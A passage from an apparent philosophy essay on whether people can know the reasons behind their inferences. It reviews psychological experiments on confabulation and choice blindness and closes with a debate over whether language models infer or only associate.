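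This is the strongest reply to the argument, and I think it succeeds against the conclusion as stated. But it shows only that Ruth *could* know, and leaves open what gives her the knowledge. It also would not help her if she began to wonder whether she was in Carl's position, because introspecting again would give her the same impression either way.

### Seeing that the conclusion must be true

Marcus's proposal about what Ruth has and Carl lacks begins with contradictions. A professor is packing her children's lunches when she hears that their school has closed for the day. She fumes about losing another day of writing, and goes on packing. She believes both that her children are going to school and that they are not. She can hold both beliefs only because she doesn't have them *together in mind*. Once she does, she understands that they can't both be true, and she has to give one up.

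Marcus thinks inference works the same way, except that the reasoner gains a belief. If Ruth considers together that anyone who changes jobs so often is a bad risk and that the applicant has changed jobs that often, she understands that the applicant must be a bad risk and can't help believing it. She needs no further step to get from seeing that the conclusion follows to believing it, so Carroll's Tortoise has no gap to exploit.

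This fits some experiences of reasoning well. Marcus, in *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, describes a father who finds more money missing from his wallet and infers that his son is stealing again. He would love to think otherwise but can't see how to avoid the conclusion. The father has some evidence about what produced his belief, since wishful thinking would have led him to the opposite one. But fear and dislike can also produce beliefs that people would rather not have.

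Marcus treats seeing the support and believing the conclusion as a single act because he thinks any gap between them would allow the wrong kind of cause to produce the belief. A demon might notice what someone's beliefs entail and cause her to believe it. He might even give her a lasting disposition to believe whatever her other beliefs support. She would believe the right things at the right times without inferring them, because her own assessment of the support would play no part. Adding a separate belief that her premises support her conclusion would not make this inference, as Smithies's version of the depressive showed.

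What Marcus should say about Carl depends on whether Carl has his two premises together in mind. If he does, he understands that the conclusion must be true, and by Marcus's account he believes it in believing them. He has therefore inferred it, even though his dislike would have led him to the same conclusion. But perhaps he has never applied his rule about changing jobs to anyone he liked, and would forget it at once if a friend applied. If he doesn't have the premises together in mind, his sense that the applicant must be a bad risk is an imitation of Ruth's. Marcus allows for something similar when he says that a reasoner may have "the mere illusion of understanding", although he is explaining how inferences go wrong, not how people can fail to infer.

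The second answer preserves the difference between Ruth and Carl, but Carl, who already couldn't tell whether his premises had produced his conclusion, now can't tell whether he understood that it must be true or only felt as if he did. Marcus shouldn't expect the difference to be felt, because he says that his belief that his name is Eric is in mind even when he isn't thinking about it. He connects having a belief in mind with being ready to say immediately that one has it, but Carl is as ready as Ruth to state both premises.

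Jenkins gives an even larger role to the reasoner's knowledge of what she is doing. On the usual view, someone infers a conclusion if accepting the premises causes her, in the right way, to accept it. Jenkins thinks that the inference is itself the conscious act of accepting the conclusion, and that this act is an inference because the person knows that she is inferring. This knowledge is part of the act, so she doesn't have to trace the act's causes. The view is attractive for deliberate reasoning, since someone halfway through a proof can usually say that she is deriving one line from another without investigating which thought caused which.

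Jenkins's account allows two verdicts on Carl. The first is that he inferred, and knew it, just as Ruth did. If causes don't decide whether an act is an inference, it may not matter that Carl's dislike caused his act. But knowing that he inferred would not help him learn why he believes that the applicant is a bad risk. The second is that Carl did not infer. In that case he only thought he knew that he was inferring, because nobody can know what is false. Jenkins would then have to explain why Carl's act lacked the knowledge that Ruth's had, and the obvious explanation is that Carl's dislike produced the act. Carl would also have to distinguish knowing that he is inferring from merely thinking he knows it.

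### Whether people can be wrong about their own reasons

The dispute over premise 3 is partly about basing. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes four kinds of account, which differ on whether Carl's belief rests on the job record. On causal accounts it doesn't, because the record didn't produce the belief. Dispositional accounts give the same result, because he would not revise his belief if he learned that the record was wrong. On doxastic accounts the belief does rest on the record, because the record seems to him to be a good reason. It also does on the remaining accounts, because he would cite the record in defence of his belief.

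The first two kinds of account let Carl be wrong about his reasons in much the way he might be wrong about what gave him indigestion. Gilbert Harman accepted this. According to Leite's *On Justifying and Being Justified* (2004), Harman thought that wondering whether something is one of your reasons means wondering whether it influenced your conclusion, and he was pessimistic about people's ability to find out. The other two kinds give Carl's own judgment more authority, since he is much better placed to know how the record strikes him and what he would say about it.

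If the causal accounts are right, someone can be wrong about her reasons without being biased. Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* gives the example of So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs with that appearance are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend points to the dog and says it is a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun has two good reasons in mind, and both seem to her to support her belief about the dog's breed. If only one of them produced the belief, she may have no way of telling which.

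Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, argue that accounts of what it is to base a belief on a reason face a dilemma. Some appeal to a neutral process, which leaves out the believer's own activity. Others add principles linking the reason to the belief, which demand too much of ordinary believers and threaten a regress.

### A good argument that did not produce the belief

Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is less deceived than Carl. In the version Bondy and Carter discuss, he realises that without his faith in the cards, public opinion would sway him too much to see that the evidence clears his client. He is aware of a conclusive reason for his belief, but also aware that his faith in the cards keeps him believing it. This leaves open whether he has inferred his client's innocence from the evidence.

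Bondy and Carter think that he has. They hold that a person takes one thing to support another when she believes that *her own belief* in the first is a good reason for *her own belief* in the second, and that someone who has all three beliefs holds the second on the basis of the first. They specify the person's own beliefs because of another of Neta's cases. Roderick, who is dying, consoles himself that he at least solved a famous problem in philosophy. Timothy then proves that the solution fails. Roderick thinks that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, which causes him to believe the conclusion without inferring it. Bondy and Carter explain that he sees how one claim supports the other but hasn't connected his own two beliefs.

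This explanation is insufficient. Roderick could easily also think, while despairing, that his belief about the failed solution is a good reason for his belief about his life. If despair alone still causes his belief about his life, it's hard to see how this extra thought could mean that he inferred it.

To remove distractions from Lehrer's lawyer example, Bondy and Carter imagine a lawyer who works for brain scientists. The scientists have made it impossible for evidence about her client's guilt or innocence to affect whether she believes he is innocent. Through careful reasoning, she recognises that she has good evidence of his innocence, and she would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter find it intuitive that she has inferred that he is innocent and that her evidence justifies her belief. They do not insist that Lehrer's lawyer *knows* that his client is innocent, since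 he could easily have drawn a different card. But they challenge causal theorists to explain why the evidence's lack of effect should matter when the inference is otherwise normal.

A causal theorist could answer that the lawyer has two beliefs, and that her reasoning produced only one of them. It produced her belief that the evidence shows her client is innocent, which she would give up if she learned that a key document was forged. She would keep her belief that he is innocent, which her reasoning did not produce. On this view, the case seems to contain a normal inference because it does contain one, whose conclusion is the belief about the evidence.

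If Bondy and Carter are right, Carl has also inferred his conclusion, because he believes that his belief about the record is a good reason for it. He could discover this by introspection, but knowing that he had inferred the conclusion would then not tell him what produced it. Bondy and Carter allow that cases like the lawyer's may be exceptional, since perhaps only people whose assessments of evidence normally control their beliefs can infer. Awareness of reasons would then usually be a good guide to what produced a belief, though it would not help anyone recognise the exceptions.

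### Declaring one's reasons

Leite objects to treating people as spectators of their own reasons. If someone asks Ruth why she thinks the applicant is a bad risk, she answers by thinking about the applicant, not by investigating herself. If she said that, to the best of her knowledge, her reason was the job record, and that she was pretty sure of it, we would want to tell her to make up her mind. Leite concludes that a person who sincerely declares her reasons normally commits herself to holding the belief for those reasons. She thereby makes them her reasons rather than just reporting them, much as sincerely saying "I intend to go" normally settles what one intends.

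He supports this by pointing to how we criticise people. Suppose a colleague shows Ruth that the dates in the record are misprinted. If she had only been offering a hypothesis about what moves her, she could reply that the record may not have been her reason, so her belief may still be justified. But that reply would be a dodge, because having offered the record as her reason, she ought to find a better one or give up the belief.

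Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, adds the example of a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. When asked whether these are good reasons to think so, he says he has no idea. His answer is strange in the same way as the woman's denial that the rain supports her conclusion, and it points to the same commitment. But that commitment is about moles and lawns, and does not show what went on in the man's head.

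Leite also imagines people in whom reasoning to a conclusion always causes beliefs other than their premises to start sustaining it. He says it would be perverse to count those other beliefs as their reasons. This seems right, but a causal theorist can agree, because those beliefs sustain the conclusion in the wrong way to count as reasons. The example shows that a belief can sustain a conclusion without being a reason for it, but it doesn't show that a belief can be someone's reason for a conclusion without helping to explain why they hold it.

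Leite thinks that a belief rests on a reason when two conditions hold. The person must endorse the reason and be committed to responding appropriately if it proves inadequate, and these attitudes must help to explain her belief, thinking and conduct. Someone who rationalises fails the second condition. He may offer his reasons sincerely, and even rely on them when deliberating alone, but they don't explain why he believes what he does, and declaring them doesn't make them the basis of his belief.

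Leite holds that Ruth can settle what her reasons are by declaring them, but that Carl can't, because he is rationalising. Yet Carl would declare his reasons just as sincerely. To know that her declaration had settled what her reasons are, Ruth would need to know that she was not rationalising, and she can't know that from her sincerity.

Leite points out that many beliefs rest on no particular reasons until someone asks for them. He holds his belief that he lives in the United States for no specific reasons, for example, though he could give plenty. By committing herself to the job record in a successful declaration, Ruth can make her belief rest on it from now on. But as in Boghossian's objection to Scanlon's proposal, she can't make it true that she reasoned from the record earlier.

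### Explaining a belief and defending it

Siegel distinguishes a person's *explanatory reasons*, the factors that lead them to a verdict, from their *defensive reasons*, the considerations they offer in its favour. She discusses a study by Uhlmann and Cohen in which participants judged that a man, Michael, would make a good police chief, and defended the verdict with comparative ratings of qualifications. They would have reached the same verdict even if the ratings had been switched. Siegel holds that people can sometimes know their explanatory reasons, but that these are harder to find by introspection without much reflection.

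For Siegel, explanatory reasons determine which inference a person made, if she made one. Defensive reasons are at best a fallible clue to that inference. People sometimes defend a verdict by reciting a claim they don't believe, and such a claim can't serve as a premise for what they do believe. Carl may be doing this with his rule about changing jobs, which he would forget if a friend were involved.

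Defensive reasons can still help sustain a belief. The Brains Blog discussion includes Siegel's suggestion that a belief may need some defence to last, but no particular one. In one version of Carl's case, his low opinion of the applicant would have faded if he had found nothing to say against her. The job changes help sustain his belief, but any other fault would have done as well. If he says he believes she is a bad risk because of the job changes, he is right that they make a difference but misunderstands how they do so.

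One commenter on Siegel's post replies that people can't *simply* be wrong about their reasons. The commenter argues that such a mistake needs a special explanation, such as repression or self-deception, and that if these mistakes were normal, we could no longer think of ourselves as rational agents. This may be true of mistakes like Carl's, but it is less plausible for So-Hyun. She could be mistaken, without any repression or self-deception, about whether her friend's remark or her own memory led her to her belief. Both were good reasons, so she would have been rational to rely on either.

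## Experiments on how well people know what produced their conclusions

By controlling what people see or hear, an experimenter can sometimes find out what So-Hyun could not. If half of a large group hear her friend's remark about the dog and the other half do not, the difference in belief between the halves is the remark's effect. The experimenter can then ask those who heard the remark why they hold the belief, and compare their answers with that effect. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone gives a false explanation without realising that she is making it up.

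### Stockings on a table

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known experiment of this type. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. A similar preference appeared when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

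Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it. Someone explaining why she liked a stocking mentions its weave rather than its place on the table because only the weave is a plausible reason for liking it.

The experiment may not show quite this much. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people were "shopping around", holding off from the earlier items in favour of the later ones. A shopper who worked from left to right might have thought at each step that the new pair was at least as good as the last. That thought would then have guided her choice, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair she looked at last. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised this objection in a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious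 influences on decisions. They argued that a fair test must ask about whatever immediately guided the choice, and position may have been a more distant cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case are wrong about what introspection is aimed at.

On this objection, a shopper who says that the last pair seemed as good as any is not mistaken, but one who praises its finer weave still is, because the pairs did not differ in weave. Even her mistake is little evidence about inference, because position is not a premise and nothing suggests that anyone reasoned from it. The experiment shows that people can overlook a mere cause of a judgement, as Carl does when he reads the applicant's surname.

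### Whether people know more than observers

In the same article, Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to Carl's situation. Women read a long portfolio about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the portfolio described her as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how much each factor had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who saw no portfolio, said how such factors would affect their own ratings.

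The table gives correlations, on which 1 means perfect agreement about which details mattered and 0 means no relation.

| **Rating** | **Readers' reports and observers' guesses** | **Readers' reports and actual effects** |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The observers were about as accurate as the readers on every rating, and on intelligence their guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. They also propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer could manage from a general description of the situation.

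This is a sensible standard for experimenters who want proof of introspection, but someone can fail it and still have introspective knowledge. A dentist may be able to tell from an X-ray which tooth hurts, but the patient still knows it by feeling the pain. Similarly, the readers may have known from their own thinking that the credentials made the applicant seem intelligent, while the observers knew it from general experience. The other three ratings are stronger evidence against introspection, because readers who were consulting their own thinking should not have made so many of the same mistakes as the observers.

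Each correlation rests on only five details, so one unusual detail could change it a great deal. Because each woman read a single portfolio, the experiment measures only the average effect of the spilled coffee. Even if the readers all underestimated that effect, each might still have known whether the coffee mattered more to her than to most people. Critics later argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate, reanalysed the data, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes.

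Research comparing people's reports with those of observers eventually stalled. The psychologist Peter White, quoted in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), explained that nobody could establish how much introspection contributed to a report, or assume that more introspection would make the report more accurate.

### Inferences that people deny or claim to have made

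The experiments most relevant to inference are those in which psychologists think people reasoned their way to a belief without knowing it. In one by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first swallowed a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people would conclude that the pill was making their hearts race, so the shocks were not so bad.

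Only 3 of 12 people who had taken the pill said they had thought anything like this. In one typical answer, a participant said he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter described the theory, people usually said that many others probably reasoned this way but that they had not. Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that he got the same response in his experiment on painful initiations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat that experiment as a case of unconscious inference.

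If the people in the shock experiment inferred something, they did not know it, but perhaps they inferred nothing. The experiment establishes that the information about the pill changed how much electric current they accepted, and the information might have done this simply by calming them. Nisbett and Wilson recognise this, but say that people's reports would still be wrong if some other process were responsible, because the reports left out the pill altogether. That is enough to show that people were ignorant of a cause, though not that they were ignorant of an inference. The initiation research provides better evidence of inference, because the effect there depended on one of the supposed premises.

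The same uncertainty affects a classic problem-solving experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, apparently by accident. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

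The swinging cord may have given Maier's participants the premise that a cord can be made to swing within reach. Or it may only have made them think of pendulums, as darkness made the woman in Siegel's example think of lightbulbs. Most of the participants did not know that the cord had influenced them at all, so they could not have told us which of these happened.

People can also claim to have drawn a conclusion from reasons that the conclusion itself produced. In Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *The Halo Effect*, students watched an interview with a lecturer who had a European accent and who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while those who saw the warm version found them appealing. The students who disliked him said that these features had lowered their opinion of him. They denied that their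 opinion had affected how they saw the features, although the experiment showed that it had. Carl makes a similar mistake when he holds the applicant's job changes against her because he already dislikes her. The students may still have been partly right, because once the accent began to irritate them, it could have made them dislike the lecturer more.

### Justifying an answer and then rejecting it

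In 1976, Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason tested whether people's justifications reveal how they reason. They gave separate groups different answers to the same reasoning problem, told each group that its answer was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever answer they received and were generally very confident that the reasons were right.

The experiment shows that someone can find reasons for a conclusion, and feel sure of them, without having inferred the conclusion from them. The readiness to cite reasons, which Audi's fourth condition requires, is therefore a weak sign of inference. The experiment does not show that the participants were wrong about their own reasoning, because they had not reached these answers themselves.

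*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which people assessed their own arguments. In the first, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, this answer and explanation were really their own, and the experimenters told them that they had originally given a different answer.

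When the experimenters explained the trick at the end, 53% of people said they had noticed it, but only about a third of these could say which problem was involved. Of those who had not noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They were also fairly good at telling bad arguments from good ones, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for correct answers. So they were not just defending whatever answer they believed they had given.

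In the second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change the answer. On the problem later used for the trick, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. They changed correct answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%), so writing an argument evidently did little to help them find their mistakes. Later, 46% said they had noticed the trick, and the rest rejected 58% of their own arguments, again more often when the answer was wrong.

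In both experiments, people who had answered the crucial problem correctly were more likely to notice the trick, so excluding those who noticed complicates the results by removing many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the research, suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying attention. Inattention might explain why they failed to recognise their own arguments, but it doesn't explain well why they judged those arguments better the second time.

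Trouche and colleagues may have been too quick to conclude that reasoning mostly supplied justifications for answers that people had already reached by intuition. An argument written after an answer cannot have produced the answer, but it can describe an inference that did. Someone may infer an answer in two seconds, as the woman in the rain does, and then take a minute to set out her premises. The experiments do not show how many participants did this, but they do show that people can find their own argument convincing when they write it and unconvincing a few minutes later, when they think it is someone else's.

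### Moral principles people use but cannot state

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked people to explain their own judgements, whereas Evans and Wason had supplied the answers. The researchers used pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it and saves five people. In the story paired with it, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from five people and, as a side effect, drops a man onto the side track. This pair tested an *intention principle*, that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. Other pairs tested an *action principle*, that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, and a *contact principle*, that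 harm is worse when it involves touching the victim.

The 332 participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. Their average ratings followed the relevant principle in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Participants then saw, side by side, pairs they had judged in line with a principle, and had to explain why their ratings differed. A justification counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The table shows the results for the 526 usable justifications, each of which could fall into more than one row.

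| **Justification** | **Action** | **Intention** | **Contact** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip, or cited facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

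(The two people who classified the justifications often disagreed about which belonged in the second row, so those figures are less reliable.)

The explanations in the last row may be confabulations, or people may simply have pressed the wrong button. Cushman and colleagues reasoned that if they were all such mistakes, they should be equally common whichever principle a pair tested. They followed 9% of the pairs that people judged for the intention and contact principles, and 5% of those for the action principle. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people confabulated some of the explanations because they could find no justification.

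Another explanation is that some participants never used the intention principle. Its average effect was often small, about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale in four of the six pairs, so many of the people whose ratings fit the principle may have given slightly different ratings for no particular reason. They would then struggle to justify the difference. The researchers checked whether the size of the average effect explained the differences between principles, and it did not. But their check covered only 18 pairs and could not show which individuals had been guided by the principle. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examined the same principle, known in philosophy as the doctrine of double effect, with a large set of responses collected online, and also found that people's justifications did not match their judgements.

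If many participants did use the principle, they knew the facts of both stories but often could not say which fact had made the difference. They would then be like the man in the post office, who noticed the clerk's manner without knowing that it led him to think her kind. A defender of Boghossian could say that these people took the facts to support their verdict without being able to state the principle, as he allows at every grade of inference below 2.0. However, participants only had to point to a relevant difference between the stories to give a sufficient justification, even if they could not state a principle.

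People may have worked out the action principle only when asked to explain themselves, so the high figure for it does not prove that they reasoned from it consciously. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. The contact principle seems to illustrate the problem. Many people identified it but said that touching the victim should not matter, so they are unlikely to have knowingly relied on it a few minutes earlier.

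### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person's explanation is false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. Three times in each session, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people did not notice the switch, an effect the researchers call *choice blindness*.

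How often people noticed depends on how one counts:

- At the time, people noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%.
- Even with unlimited time to choose and two very different faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.
- Adding the swaps that people claimed in a later interview to have noticed brings the overall figure to at most 26%.
- People become suspicious after catching one swap, so the researchers also recalculated the rate without any trials that followed a first detection. This made it significantly lower.

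These are percentages of swaps, not of people. The similarity of the two faces made no difference overall, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Some may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it, though Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the later interviews had ruled this out as an explanation of the effect.

Some explanations clearly described the swapped-in photograph. A person who had chosen a blonde woman, for instance, might say that he picked her for her dark hair. Others still fit the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Independent judges rated explanations of swapped and genuine choices as equally detailed, emotional and confident. In a follow-up with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of swaps, Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 163 explanations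 of swapped choices and 228 of genuine ones, and found very few differences.

If the two kinds of explanation are so alike, an explanation's detail and confidence are no evidence that it comes from knowledge of how one chose. The researchers suggest that we might also have to suspect the genuine explanations, but that doesn't follow, any more than Carl's mistake shows that Ruth lacks knowledge.

People may also have been answering a slightly different question. Someone holding a photograph of a dark-haired woman may find that he likes her hair and say so. His remark would accurately describe his present preference, but not why he made his choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake. People rejected an outcome they had wanted, with great confidence, because they had reached it by an incorrect action. This suggests that people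 infer what they chose partly from what they just did, as an observer would.

### Asking sooner and asking better

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people to explain themselves afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this is the wrong way to use verbal reports. A person who thinks aloud while working on a problem can report what she is attending to without theorising about causes. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". If an experimenter asks her later why she did it that way, she may have to reconstruct an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people about things they had never attended to, or asked for explanations when descriptions would have been more reliable.

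The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can describe the intermediate results of their thinking, such as the sixty and the forty-two, but deny that these results are the process of getting to a hundred and two. They also say their experiments cannot show that people could *never* report their mental processes accurately, because they did not interrupt anyone in the middle of a process or coach people in how to introspect.

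In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant describe in detail how she had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. So the low detection rates in the original experiment reflect how much people usually find out about their choices, and they can find out more with help.

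However, a person can detect a swap just by remembering which face she chose. The interviews made people think about their choices for longer, which could have improved their memory of the face without showing them why they preferred it. To show that guided introspection uncovers causes, an experiment would have to compare the reasons people give in such interviews with influences that the experimenter controls.

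Researchers can also give introspection a fair chance by studying many judgements by the same person. They calculate how much weight she gives to each consideration, and ask her to estimate the weights herself. In older studies, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, and stockbrokers judged the prospects of companies. Their estimates differed seriously from the calculated weights, but in almost every study the two corresponded at least somewhat. Nisbett and Wilson reply that these people had learned explicit rules about how much each factor should count, and could have recited them before seeing any cases. Researchers can test this by asking for the weights in advance.

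More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues studied ordinary people choosing between options that differ in several ways, such as price and size. They found that people could report fairly accurately how much each feature influenced their choices. Few people have formal rules for such choices, so Nisbett and Wilson's reply is weaker here. But these findings are about preferences, and a person can know that she cares more about price than size without knowing which of her beliefs led her to a conclusion.

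### Premises, support and causes

None of this gives people much reason to doubt that they know what they are thinking at the time. If asked at once, the woman in the rain could probably say that she had been thinking about the rain, but she would be less reliable a few minutes later. Many of Trouche's participants failed to recognise arguments they had written earlier in a ten-minute experiment.

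She probably does feel that the rain supports her conclusion, but that feeling is weaker evidence of how she reached it than she might expect. The participants who later rejected their own arguments presumably found those arguments convincing when they wrote them. And if people can feel confident in reasons for an answer that an experimenter has just given them, a feeling of support can arise after the conclusion and play no part in producing it.

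People do worst at identifying causes, though the experiments may exaggerate how badly they do. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Many of the causes people missed, such as the position of a stocking, were not premises anyone would have offered. When the cause was a good premise, as when an applicant's credentials affected judgments of her intelligence, people identified it correctly. Ruth may find this somewhat reassuring, since she says the job record convinced her, and job records often do convince people.

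But Carl cites the record too, and common knowledge about what convinces people would lead them both to the same answer. To test whether introspection adds anything, an experimenter would have to give the same record to people like Ruth and people like Carl, make sure that it produced the conclusion only in the first group, and compare their explanations. The choice-blindness experiments come closest, because they compare explanations of choices people made with explanations of choices they did not make. The explanations differed very little, but the participants were choosing between faces, not drawing conclusions from premises.

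## Whether language models infer or only associate

Psychologists cannot replace Ruth's thought about the job record with a different one and see whether her conclusion changes. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model, and they can also record every number it computes. It should therefore be easier to find out what produced a model's answer than what produced Ruth's, but whether a model ever infers anything is a separate question.

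A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current models are *transformers*. At each position in the text, a transformer computes long lists of numbers in a series of layers. Some layers work on one position at a time, while *attention* layers carry information between positions. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. A simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Training sets the *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the numbers it computes from a particular text are temporary. If a user tells a chatbot that the noise on the roof was a garden hose, the remark affects what the model computes from then on because it becomes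 part of the text. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", but this term does not settle whether the model infers in the psychological sense.

### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that such systems do not think at all, in which case they do not infer either. The argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
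2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

If both are true, ChatGPT does not think, since otherwise it would have to be both rational and not rational.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that for Stoljar and Zhang, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. This standard is low enough that people who commit the usual fallacies still meet it. To support premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine an individual whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They think it is better to suppose that this individual is not a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one.

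Premise 2 depends on what beliefs a model could reason from. Stoljar and Zhang hold that these beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns of words and not about the world. For example, a model might believe that "Austin" usually follows "the capital of Texas is", and conclude that Austin is the capital of Texas. It would then be constantly confusing words with the things they stand for. If its conclusions were about words too, its inferences would be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

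This reasoning seems incomplete. Someone who knew nothing about Texas, but knew how often people write that sentence, would have good evidence that Austin is the capital if she also believed that people usually write the truth. So premise 2 requires both that models' premises are about words and that models have nothing like this belief about what people write. Some also dispute the claim that models only have information about words. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go to the other extreme and argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) more cautiously treats our everyday habit of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots as a reason to think they have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It advises more caution about attributing consciousness.

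Gottlieb and colleagues attack premise 1. They argue that if ChatGPT is irrational, it makes incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and anything that infers is thinking. A maths teacher who finds a bad step in a student's homework does not conclude that the student inferred nothing. Gottlieb and colleagues add that three very different theories of inference support this. For example, on Boghossian's view, inferring requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, and someone who does so wrongly still meets that condition, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view allows inferences to follow bad built-in rules.

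Buckner treats the simplest inferences as judgements of similarity, and describes lions that have learned to hunt giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a lioness who fails to notice that the sand is slightly too shallow to stop a giraffe from kicking. When she judges that this giraffe is like the others and it kicks her in the head, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

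All this shows that a thinker can infer badly, but not that one could do so every time. The maths student presumably gets other steps right. A person who makes an illegal move in chess may still be playing chess, but not if they have never made a legal one. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise say that someone who never inferred well would not be thinking. Examples of bad inference therefore don't refute premise 1, and premise 2 is the weaker of the two.

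### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that language models have mental states about the world. They distinguish being irrational from being *arational*, which means not being open to rational assessment at all. Rocks are arational because they don't think, but there might also be arational thinkers, whose thoughts follow one another only by association. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think, are like this.

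They apply the test of whether reasons can change a transition or only retraining can. Besides extinction, they consider *counterconditioning*, which changes an association by attaching the opposite value to it, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. They claim that only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and conclude that these transitions are probably associative. They support the claim by considering four ways to change a model's behaviour.

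One way to weaken an association in a language model is to continue its training. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link would gradually fade. Gottlieb and colleagues consider this a clear case of extinction.

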